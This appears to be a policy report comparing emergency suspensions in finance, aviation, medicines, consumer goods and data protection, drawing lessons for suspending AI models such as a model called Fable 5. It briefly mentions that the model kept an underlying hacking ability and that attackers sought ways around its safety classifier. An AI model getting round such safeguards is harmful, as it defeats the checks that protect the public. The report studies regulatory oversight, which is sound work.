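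ESMA renewed both its binary options ban and its CFD limits three times. The ban's renewals began on 2 October 2018, 2 January 2019 and 2 April 2019. EUFIMAR's *ESMA Decisions*, a university list, includes the last two. The ban expired on 1 July 2019 and the CFD limits on 31 July.

The first renewal shows that a review can narrow a ban while extending it. ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) drew on a survey of national regulators, 20 of which replied. ESMA found no evidence against its original finding of harm, and noted that no EU regulator had yet adopted its own ban. But it had new evidence on one type of binary option, which ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus, and did not let the provider profit from the client's loss. The German regulator had received no complaints about the main product of this type. ESMA exempted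 the type, along with options that could never pay back less than the client had paid. In the CFD rules, it introduced a shorter risk warning because the original did not fit some advertising formats.

ESMA reported that by the end of its ban, the EU generally had no authorised retail market in binary options. The effect of the CFD limits is less clear. The number of accounts, trading volume and clients' total funds all fell from the same period a year earlier, and brokers closed fewer positions automatically. The share of profitable accounts stayed about the same, so the limits seem to have made losses smaller but no less common. There was no control group, and some of the fall in trading may be due to the end of the cryptocurrency boom of late 2017.

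Clients and brokers also found ways around the rules. More clients asked for professional status, which took them outside the protection. Others moved to turbos, a similar leveraged product, or to unregulated brokers. Some EU firms referred clients to providers outside the EU. Those providers may serve EU clients only if the clients approach them first, but ESMA knew that some were approaching clients themselves. The renewed ban prohibited firms from knowingly helping anyone evade it, though ESMA had to rely on national regulators to enforce this.

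Those regulators then made the restrictions permanent. When ESMA announced its measures, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it expected to consult on permanent ones. Italy's regulator, CONSOB, reasoned that ESMA could not renew its ban indefinitely, and that brokers might start offering binary options again once it lapsed. Nearly all national regulators adopted their own rules, and by early 2020 ESMA had published 51 opinions on them. Most of the rules matched ESMA's terms, but some differed.

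The temporary ban gave national regulators a year to write permanent ones. This worked because every country had a regulator with the power to take over, and because ESMA had already assembled the evidence. ESMA's overview lists no other temporary ban that ESMA has imposed. National regulators have gone further. The Dutch regulator limited turbos in 2021, and the German regulator made proposals on the same product in 2025.

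### What ESMA wanted changed

In its 2020 advice, ESMA called its experience of the power positive but complained about the time limit. Each review required data from across the EU, and by the time ESMA had collected, analysed and translated it, the next review was close. ESMA also thought that a harmful product was unlikely to become safe within a few months. It asked the Commission for a way to make temporary EU measures permanent or, failing that, to let them last up to 18 months.

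Industry was divided. Some firms said that repeated renewals already undermined the idea of a temporary power. One trade association complained that three months was too short for firms to plan around. ESMA's advisory group of market participants and consumers favoured permanent measures, with a yearly review of whether they were still needed. The EU had already agreed to the six-month interval when ESMA gave its advice. The text in force in November 2025 contains neither the 18-month limit nor a way to make measures permanent.

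ESMA's argument is convincing for binary options, because the negative return is part of the product and no broker could have fixed it in six months. It is much less convincing for a fault that the maker can fix. Fable 5's new classifier was ready within 18 days, and an 18-month suspension would have given officials little reason to review the suspension promptly.

Article 42 lets a regulator ban sales "in or from" its country. A broker based in another member state must therefore follow the ban when it serves retail clients in that country, even if its home country's rules are looser. The regulator can also restrict what its own firms sell abroad. When two countries each regulate sales both in and from their territory, their rules can conflict. ESMA had published general guidance on this, but in its advice it also asked the Commission to clarify which rules apply and which regulator should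 enforce them.

It also pointed out that the power does not cover fund management companies. If ESMA banned the sale of a type of fund, banks and brokers would have to stop selling it, but the company running the fund could keep selling it directly. An AI law that covered developers but not the cloud companies that resell their models could leave a similar gap.

### Emergency limits on short selling

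ESMA has an older emergency power to restrict short selling across the EU, under Article 28 of the 2012 Short Selling Regulation. A short seller sells shares he does not own, usually borrowed ones, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In a crisis, regulators fear that short sellers will drive down a weak bank's share price until depositors and lenders panic.

The UK asked the EU's highest court to annul Article 28. It argued that the article gave an agency very wide political discretion, which EU principles on delegation forbid, and that the treaty article on harmonising national laws was the wrong legal basis for it. In January 2014 the court rejected the whole challenge. It found Article 28 lawful because so many conditions limited the agency's power (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, 2014).

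ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border implications, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consider how far the measure would address the threat, and avoid disproportionate damage to markets. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, and notify the national regulators concerned. ESMA had to review the measure at least every three months, from which the court inferred that measures could only be temporary. The court found that these limits made the power precise enough for judges to review.

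Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), a note from the chambers of the barristers who had argued the UK's case, observes that to uphold the power, the court had to stress how narrow it was. The UK's side had lost and had an interest in reading the judgment that way, but the court's own summary supports it. The judgment doesn't settle how many of the conditions on an agency's power could be removed before the power became unlawful.

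National regulators can also restrict short selling. Britain's retained version of the provision, *Article 24 Period of restrictions*, allows a restriction to last up to three months. It expires automatically unless the regulator renews it, which the regulator may do while the grounds for it continue.

### American and British time limits

The United States and the UK both give their financial regulators temporary powers with firmer end dates than ESMA's.

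| Power | Longest first period | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA product ban | Three months until 2022; now a review at least every six months | No fixed maximum; yearly after two renewals |
| National provisional product ban in the EU | Three months | None on a provisional basis |
| US emergency order under section 12(k)(2) | Ten business days | Up to 30 calendar days in total |
| UK temporary product rules | Twelve months | None |

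Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) change or suspend market rules in an emergency without the usual notice and comment. Emergencies include sudden and excessive price swings that threaten fair and orderly markets. To extend an order beyond ten business days, the SEC must find that the emergency still exists. A court reviewing the order considers only the information the SEC had when issuing it, which protects officials who acted reasonably on facts that later proved wrong. The section also lets the SEC suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days.

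In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA make product rules without first consulting the public if the rules last no more than twelve months. The FCA can't renew them, so it has to use the year to consult on permanent rules or let the restriction lapse. It first used this power in October 2014 to limit ordinary investors' access to contingent convertible bonds, which can lose their value if the issuing bank gets into trouble. In January 2020 it banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds, after London Capital & Finance failed and thousands of savers lost money. The FCA later replaced both temporary measures with permanent rules.

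The British power can shut a company out of a market for twelve months without consultation, which would be harsh if regulators used it on weak evidence. The SEC's thirty-day limit is easier on the company but may be too short to establish what went wrong. The SEC can accept that limit because many of its emergencies end within weeks.

### What the 2008 bans did

The best evidence on emergency bans comes from the 2008 financial crisis. On 18 September, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC used section 12(k) to ban short sales of almost 800 financial stocks, and exchanges later added more stocks to the list. The SEC extended the order once, and it ended on 8 October after 14 trading days. Regulators in many other countries imposed bans around the same time.

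In *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano used daily data on 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Governments had started and lifted their bans on different dates, and often covered only some stocks, so Beber and Pagano could compare stocks under a ban with other stocks, and the same stock before, during and after a ban.

They found that the bans made markets less liquid. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for small companies and for stocks without listed options, which offer another way to bet on a fall. Prices also took longer to reflect new information, particularly in falling markets. The bans were mainly meant to hold prices up, but they failed to do so, except possibly for financial stocks in the United States.

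The US ban on short selling may not be an exception, because the SEC announced it just as the government was preparing a huge rescue of the banks, which would have raised their share prices anyway. *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), by Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang, tried to separate the ban's effect from the rescue's by looking at stocks that exchanges added to the ban list later. Those stocks did not rise when they were added, so the rescue is the likelier cause of the earlier gains. The ban cut short selling in large companies' shares by about 77%, but trading conditions in the banned stocks became much worse.

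*Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (2021), by Beber, Pagano and two colleagues, found no sign that the bans of 2008 and of the eurozone crisis in 2011 made banks more stable. Regulators had hoped to prevent bank runs, a benefit that could have justified wider trading spreads. The study matched financial institutions whose shares were covered by a ban with similar ones that had no ban, and the estimated risk of default rose more among the covered institutions. Regulators tend to protect the banks they are most worried about, which could produce this pattern on its own, and the matching may not have removed all of that bias.

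The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said at the end of 2008 that the commission would on balance not ban short selling again. The danger was real, since banks were failing the month the ban was imposed, but he misjudged how much harm the ban would avert. In the rough rule for suspensions, *p* was high but *H*, the harm averted, was small, because short sellers were not the main reason banks were in trouble. Anthropic made the same kind of argument about Fable 5.

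Regulators had little time to study the effects of banning short selling in September 2008, but the SEC's short deadline at least kept the American ban to three weeks. Economists could later measure the damage by comparing the affected stocks with thousands of others that had no ban. An authority that suspends one AI model worldwide will have no such comparison group, so it would need to decide in advance what to measure, such as whether the attacks it fears become rarer during the suspension.

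## How do regulators suspend aircraft, medicines and consumer products already in use?

ESMA's bans applied only to new sales. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and consumer goods often have to stop people using products they already have, usually before investigators know what went wrong. In March 2019, dozens of aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within about a week.

### The 737 MAX, country by country

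On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make it easier to handle. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed, according to the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2020).

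Regulators at first let the aircraft keep flying. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling the fault, and EASA adopted the same order that day. Safety then depended on pilots reacting correctly. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day without a finding about the cause. Its regulator noted that both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off, and cited a principle of zero tolerance for safety hazards, as DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reported. Chinese airlines had 96 of these aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered, so grounding them because the two crashes were similar was an expensive decision. On the same day, the FAA notified other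 authorities of pending changes to MCAS and pilot training but let flights continue.

EASA suspended flights of the aircraft at 19:00 UTC on 12 March. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2019), as revised two weeks later, reasoned that similar causes "cannot be excluded" and called the suspension an interim action. EASA also barred foreign airlines from flying the aircraft into, within or out of the EU. Two Turkish Airlines flights bound for Britain, which had closed its own airspace to the aircraft, turned back.

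Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), covered US airlines everywhere and all other operators in US territory. The FAA acted under a law that lets its head issue immediate orders in an air-safety emergency. By then investigators had evidence from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and better satellite data on its path. The FAA found "some similarities" between the crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". This was better evidence than China had, but the FAA had not found that the aircraft was defective.

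Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. Airlines could get permits to fly planes without passengers to where they would be stored or repaired, and Boeing could get experimental certificates to test design changes. The export-control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 had no comparable exemption for repairs.

Like that letter, the FAA's order had no expiry date. But the FAA published it within days, along with its reasons and a way to challenge it in court, and said it would lift the order once it was no longer needed to address the emergency.

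### Did the FAA wait too long?

Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX soon after the second crash, but senior officials decided against it, the Transportation Department's inspector general found four years later (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). On 12 March, one engineer drafted an estimate that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted that this suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Detailed flight data were missing, so the engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review it.

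If spread evenly, a 25% risk over 60 days is about 0.5% a day, or 1.4% over the three days between the crash and the order. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people, so the expected loss from three days of flying was two or three lives. The true figure was probably lower, because other authorities had already grounded much of the fleet. Waiting was therefore a fairly small risk, but only because the data arrived quickly, which officials could not have been sure of on 10 March.

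FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities were acting before they had data linking the crashes. AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reported that the inspector general's office thought the FAA's delay fitted its habit of waiting for detailed data. The office recommended, among other things, that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday, a security news site.

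### What the United States owed other countries

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country that oversees an aircraft's design must send essential safety information to every country that has told it the type is on its register, and to any other country that asks. The current standards also require it to report immediately if it suspends its approval of a design, giving the cause and, if known, how long the suspension will last.

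The country where an aircraft is registered decides whether it remains fit to fly. That country must either adopt the information it receives or assess it and take its own action. The other countries were therefore entitled to information from the United States but did not have to wait for its decision.

They had good reasons not to. The American notice of 11 March described improvements that airlines did not yet have. When CAAT (2019), Thailand's regulator, suspended the larger version of the aircraft, it said it saw no evident measures to ensure the aircraft's safety from the manufacturer or the State of Design, the treaty's term for the developer's country. The consequences of a mistake also differed. A regulator that needlessly grounds a few dozen aircraft disrupts its own airlines for a while, whereas the United States was also judging the best-selling product of a major American manufacturer.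 Boeing's chief executive had telephoned President Trump to assure him that the aircraft was safe. But the inspector general's explanation was that the FAA was cautious about data, and it is hard to tell whether the call made any difference.

EASA later discovered another reason for caution. When it accepted the American certification of the 737 MAX in 2017, nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

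### Repair and return

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), sent to foreign authorities on the day the FAA lifted the order, lists the conditions for return. Airlines had to install new flight-control and display software, reroute wiring in the tail controls, test the sensors, adopt new crew procedures, retrain their pilots and test-fly each aircraft once. Only 72 of the 390 aircraft worldwide were on the US register.

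The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the many checks made before the aircraft returned to service. Airline crews tested the cockpit workload, FAA staff audited the software, and the public could comment on the design changes and the training. A board of experts from NASA, the Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on the original certification, reviewed each proposed change. Specialists from nine foreign authorities, including China's, joined a separate review of how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The FAA also did the final checks on the design changes itself, although it normally delegated some of this work to Boeing.

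The FAA then lifted the order in stages. It let newly certified aircraft fly at once, but kept the existing US fleet grounded until a directive requiring the repairs took effect. It also lifted the order for foreign-registered aircraft in US airspace, but warned in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) that it would restrict their access if their own authorities required neither the new design nor an equally safe alternative.

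| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to return | Time grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | 20 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | about 33 months |

EASA used its extra two months to finish its own assessment and consult the public. About 20 of its experts had worked on the aircraft. They reviewed the whole flight-control system as well as MCAS, and found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also push the nose down, a risk the original certification should have eliminated. EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA but, unlike the FAA, let pilots silence a warning device that had gone off by mistake and temporarily banned certain high-precision landings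 on autopilot.

According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had run its own flight tests and had not relied on others. This was nearly true, though EASA partly used other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. Ky also told the European Parliament that EASA would rely less on American approvals in future.

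After EASA's approval, member states that had closed their own airspace to the 737 MAX still had to lift those bans. In June 2019, Germany had refused entry to a Norwegian 737 MAX flying without passengers from Spain to Sweden, and the plane had to land in France.

Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the 737 Max only on 13 January 2023, over a year after China's regulator had approved the modifications. An industry insider told Yicai Global, in *China Southern Airlines Flies Boeing 737 Max After Four-Year Hiatus*, that airlines were in no hurry because Covid-19 had cut demand. Other events in a Reuters timeline may also have mattered, such as the crash of an older 737 in China in March 2022. Commercial rivalry and tension with the United States could have contributed too, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

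A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection and maintenance procedure, and each aircraft could return to service once it passed. Mechanics knew which part to inspect, so nobody had to redesign the aircraft.

### Medicines and the AstraZeneca pauses

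If public health requires urgent action, EU law lets a member state suspend a medicine's use on its own territory before a common expert body has reviewed the evidence. The state must give its reasons to the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) by the next working day. If the medicine has an EU-wide authorisation, the Commission must then start a European review. The EMA's safety committee, made up mainly of experts from national regulators, assesses the evidence and recommends what to do, and the Commission makes the final decision. The committee has up to 60 days in the standard urgent procedure, but it can work faster.

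AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine tested this division of labour in March 2021. Austria stopped using one batch on 7 March after a vaccinated person died with blood clots. Denmark paused all use on 11 March, and Norway and Iceland followed the same day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain paused on 15 March. Germany's vaccine regulator had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one.

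Governments ran the vaccination campaigns, so they could pause them without affecting the vaccine's EU authorisation. The EMA's committee ran an accelerated review of the new safety signal and reported on 18 March, a week after Denmark's pause. It found that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots. But it could not rule out a link to very rare clots combined with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. It had examined 25 such cases among roughly 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and the European Economic Area.

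Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day, though France limited it to people aged 55 and over, and Germany soon restricted it to those over 60. On 7 April the committee concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect. A week later Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines available, permanently stopped using AstraZeneca's. These decisions can be consistent, because the same risk can be worth taking in one country or age group and not in another.

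Trust in the vaccine fell around the time of the pauses. YouGov polls found that the share of Germans who considered it unsafe rose from 40% in February to 55% in mid-March. The share who considered it safe fell from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy. In Britain, which did not pause, about three quarters still thought it safe. This is consistent with the pauses having reduced trust, but people in the countries that paused had also heard more alarming news about clots, and the polls cannot separate the two effects. Opinion of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not fall much, so the public seems to have distinguished between products.

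In this case, the cost *C* in the rough rule for suspensions included lives. Every day without the vaccine left some people exposed to Covid-19, and those who lost confidence in it might have stayed unprotected after the pause ended. The regulators had some reason to pause, since the link to rare clots turned out to be real. Keeping the pause short, with a fixed date for an expert opinion, at least limited the harm it did.

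### Dangerous goods and food

For most consumer products, the EU relies on national authorities to act and to alert each other quickly. When one of them acts against a product that poses a serious risk, such as a toy with small magnets that a child could swallow, it must notify the others through a shared system called Safety Gate. The alert identifies the product, the danger and the measure taken. Authorities in the other countries must then look for the product on their own markets and report what they do, but the alert itself does not ban the product there.

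The Commission can act for the whole EU under Article 28 of the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. It may prohibit, suspend or restrict a product that poses a serious risk, but only if member states differ significantly on how to respond, other EU procedures are too slow or otherwise unsuitable, and only an EU-wide measure can remove the risk effectively.

A committee of national representatives normally votes on a European Commission measure before it takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can put the measure into force immediately, but must submit it to the committee within 14 days and repeal it if the committee rejects it. Under the EU's general rules, an urgent measure lasts at most six months.

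The previous product safety law allowed one-year measures that the Commission could renew. In 2009 the Commission used it to ban dimethylfumarate, an anti-mould chemical that had caused severe skin reactions in people who bought treated sofas and shoes. It renewed the ban each year until a permanent restriction under chemicals law replaced it in 2012. Permanent rules also replaced ESMA's ban on binary options.

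The EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, sets shorter deadlines. Under Article 53, the Commission must act when a food is clearly likely to pose a serious risk that national measures cannot contain. It can suspend sales, stop imports or set special conditions. In an emergency, it may impose these measures provisionally after consulting the member states affected and informing the rest. It must then confirm, change, revoke or extend them within 10 working days through a committee of member states, and publish its reasons.

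Under Article 54, a member state that has formally told the Commission that emergency measures are needed may adopt its own if the Commission does not act. It must immediately inform the other member states, and the Commission then has 10 working days to put the matter before the committee. The national measure can stay in place until the EU adopts one, even if the EU is deadlocked. This favours safety over trade, and it gives the Commission a reason to act quickly if it thinks the national measure is unjustified.

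### Restricting a car by software

Manufacturers can now repair some products without taking them back. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because of Autosteer, a function that helps keep the car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had investigated crashes for more than two years and concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to stop drivers misusing it by failing to pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall.

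Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update that added more prominent alerts and further checks on when drivers could use Autosteer, and locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners could keep driving their cars as usual. Under American law, this counts as a recall because the manufacturer must remedy a safety defect free of charge, even if no car goes back to a workshop.

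The update was fast, but in April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes involving updated cars. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. An authority that orders an AI company to disable one function would face the same problem, and would itself need to test the restricted model.

### What carries over to AI models

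Aviation's system of sharing safety information but letting each country make its own decision would suit AI well. The developer's country could be required to send safety information to every country where people use the model, and each of those countries could still act before the developer's country did. But a foreign AI authority would probably have less evidence. After the second crash, Ethiopia had the wreckage and the flight recorders, and investigators in Paris extracted the recordings. When a hosted model causes harm, most of the records are on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, often in another country.

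The 737 MAX also had a defect that engineers could identify. They traced the nose-down commands to software that relied on one sensor, and redesigned it so that no single failure could cause the same dive. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a reported way around the safeguards, but the model kept the underlying hacking ability. Unlike the engineers who fixed the 737 MAX, Anthropic faces attackers who will try another technique when one is blocked.

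An aircraft is also a fixed product with a serial number, so regulators could count 390 of them and require checks on each. A developer can change a hosted model, its instructions or its filters at any time without telling users. Any clearance would therefore have to apply to a specific version and set of safeguards, and the developer would have to report later changes. However, one correction reaches every user of the hosted service at once, and there are no pilots to retrain. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are more like treated sofas already in people's homes, but an authority is even less likely to find them.

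Certified repair is the hardest feature for AI regulators to copy. The FAA and EASA worked from written standards for a safe aircraft, so each could test the same repair and largely agree. AI authorities have few such standards. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may restart.

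The AstraZeneca vaccine may be a better precedent for models that nobody can fully repair. Regulators did not have the vaccine changed, but as they learned more about the risk, they added a warning and, in many countries, limited it to the age groups most likely to benefit. The US government did something similar when it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again before it allowed Fable 5 back. Health authorities, however, could compare the rate of clots in vaccinated people with the normal rate. An AI authority would need a comparable way to measure which users it could safely readmit.

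## How have national authorities suspended online and AI services?

European regulators could suspend AI services before any AI law existed, because they already enforced data protection law. Chatbots process whatever users type, which can include personal data, and developers usually train them on text that mentions real people. An authority that can stop the processing of personal data can therefore take a chatbot offline, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. Authorities in Asia have since restricted AI services through app stores and internet providers. Nearly all these orders concerned foreign companies, and they were often harder to enforce than to issue.

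### Article 66 and Norway's ban on Meta's advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives a company operating across Europe one lead authority, in the country of its main European office. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, this is the Irish authority. Other countries' authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions but usually have to wait for them.

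Article 66 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets national data protection authorities immediately adopt provisional measures in exceptional circumstances, when they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. The measures apply only in the authority's own territory and for at most three months. The authority must send the measures and its reasons without delay to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority may also request such a decision if the competent authority has failed to act.

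National financial regulators can impose provisional bans in urgent cases. These bans also last at most three months, but the regulator must give other regulators at least 24 hours' notice, whereas a data protection authority can act before explaining its decision.

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). In 2023 it used Article 66 against Meta's behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their online activity and location. The EDPB had already decided in December 2022 that Meta's contract with its users did not justify processing their data for this purpose, and Ireland had ordered Meta to comply. Meta then relied mainly on its "legitimate interest", but the EU's highest court rejected that justification for such advertising on 4 July 2023.

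Ten days later, the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, issued a temporary ban. Reuters' *Norway regulator to fine Meta over privacy breaches* (2023) quoted it as saying, "It is so clear that this is illegal". The ban ran from 4 August to 3 November, so Meta had three weeks to prepare. It was narrow, since Facebook and Instagram could keep operating and Meta could still target advertising at users who had validly consented, according to IAPP's *Norway's DPA bans behavioral advertising by Instagram, Meta* (2023).

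When Meta did not comply in time, Datatilsynet fined it one million kroner (about $100,000) a day from 14 August. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to block the measures, arguing among other things that it had received too little notice. Newsday reported that the court refused on 6 September. By 3 November the fine could have reached 82 million kroner, or roughly $8 million. Meta's worldwide revenue that year was about $135 billion, so the fine alone was unlikely to change its behaviour.

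Datatilsynet needed a decision that would outlast its own ban, so it asked the EDPB for one on 26 September and received it on 27 October. The decision took a month instead of two weeks, presumably because the two-week deadline starts only once the file is complete. The EDPB found that Meta was still breaking the law and had not carried out the Irish orders (EDPB, 2023). It also held that urgency was legally presumed because the Irish authority had not answered a Norwegian request for assistance in time. The EDPB told the Irish authority to ban the processing throughout the EEA within two weeks, and it did so on 10 November. The ban was to take effect a week after Meta was notified, about two weeks after Norway's own ban had lapsed.

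The EDPB does not always extend a national order. In 2021 Hamburg's authority temporarily barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data and asked for an EU-wide measure, but the EDPB found too little evidence to justify one, as JD Supra reported. In Norway's case, the EDPB and a court had already settled the main legal question, and the urgency came from Meta's failure to comply. A newly discovered fault in an AI model would be more like the Hamburg case, with disputed facts and little time to collect evidence.

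Norway's Privacy Appeals Board annulled the daily fine on 20 June 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Norway*). According to the board's annual report, Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the Norwegian provision on daily fines covered only cases without a cross-border element. Nothing in the law's drafting history suggested that legislators had meant it to enforce urgent orders under Article 66. The board had no power to review the ban itself, which Meta could challenge only in court. Norway had therefore adopted a European emergency power without a valid domestic penalty for ignoring it, and this was established only after the emergency had ended.

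### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act against ChatGPT without Article 66. OpenAI then had no main office in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could use its ordinary powers. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them, among other things, temporarily limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante had used this power in February 2023 against Replika, an AI companion app.

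On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The Garante opened its inquiry after reading about the fault in the press, according to its later decision on the fine. In its order of 30 March, the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, did not properly inform the people concerned, produced inaccurate information about them, and did not check users' ages.

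The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. According to Il Foglio (2023), the order would have lapsed unless the full board of four confirmed it within a month. This is a useful safeguard for a hasty first decision because the official has to persuade colleagues to keep the order in force, and the company does not have to do anything for it to lapse.

The Garante's order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done. The company itself blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It also refunded Italian subscribers. The Garante never had to ask an internet provider to block access.

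On 11 April, the full board issued Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to offer a way to correct or delete false information, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask users' ages. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* gave the company until 30 April to comply, and until September to introduce proper age verification.

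OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. It had added notices, forms and an age question, but had not retrained the model or removed the disputed data from it. Where it could not correct a false statement about someone, it offered to delete the information. The Garante accepted this, probably the only practical outcome within a month.

Garante Privacy issued its final decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), 19 months after the emergency order. It found several breaches, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later. By then the suspension had achieved its immediate purpose, and OpenAI could not recover the lost month in Italy by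 winning in court.

### What the Italian ban cost

Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it, so economists could measure how the loss affected people who depended on it. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered. But releases are rare, and broader measures of the same users' output showed no significant change.

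*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version, covering more than 36,000 users and adding Spain to the comparison. It compares how activity changed in Italy and elsewhere between the four working days from 27 March and the four from 3 April. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of output, but Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task. Italian users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's coding advice was often wrong in early 2023, and beginners may have been slow to notice the errors. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

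A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' coding activity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews and discussion with other developers rose by 9.6%. If coding activity is a fair measure of work done, the average Italian developer lost a little over one working day in the month.

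Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, since four days cannot capture the cycles of software projects. This is plausible for the overall effect but less convincing for beginners, who lost the most productivity in Bonabi and colleagues' study but briefly gained in Kreitmeir and Raschky's. That gain did shrink after two days, so beginners might have worked better at first and then missed the help. Both studies are also limited because only one country had a ban, so their results could reflect anything else that affected Italian programmers that month.

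Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 percentage points above the level expected without the ban. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use, and many employers forbid such tools, so the number of people who got around the block is unknown. If many did, both studies underestimate the harm a complete suspension would have caused.

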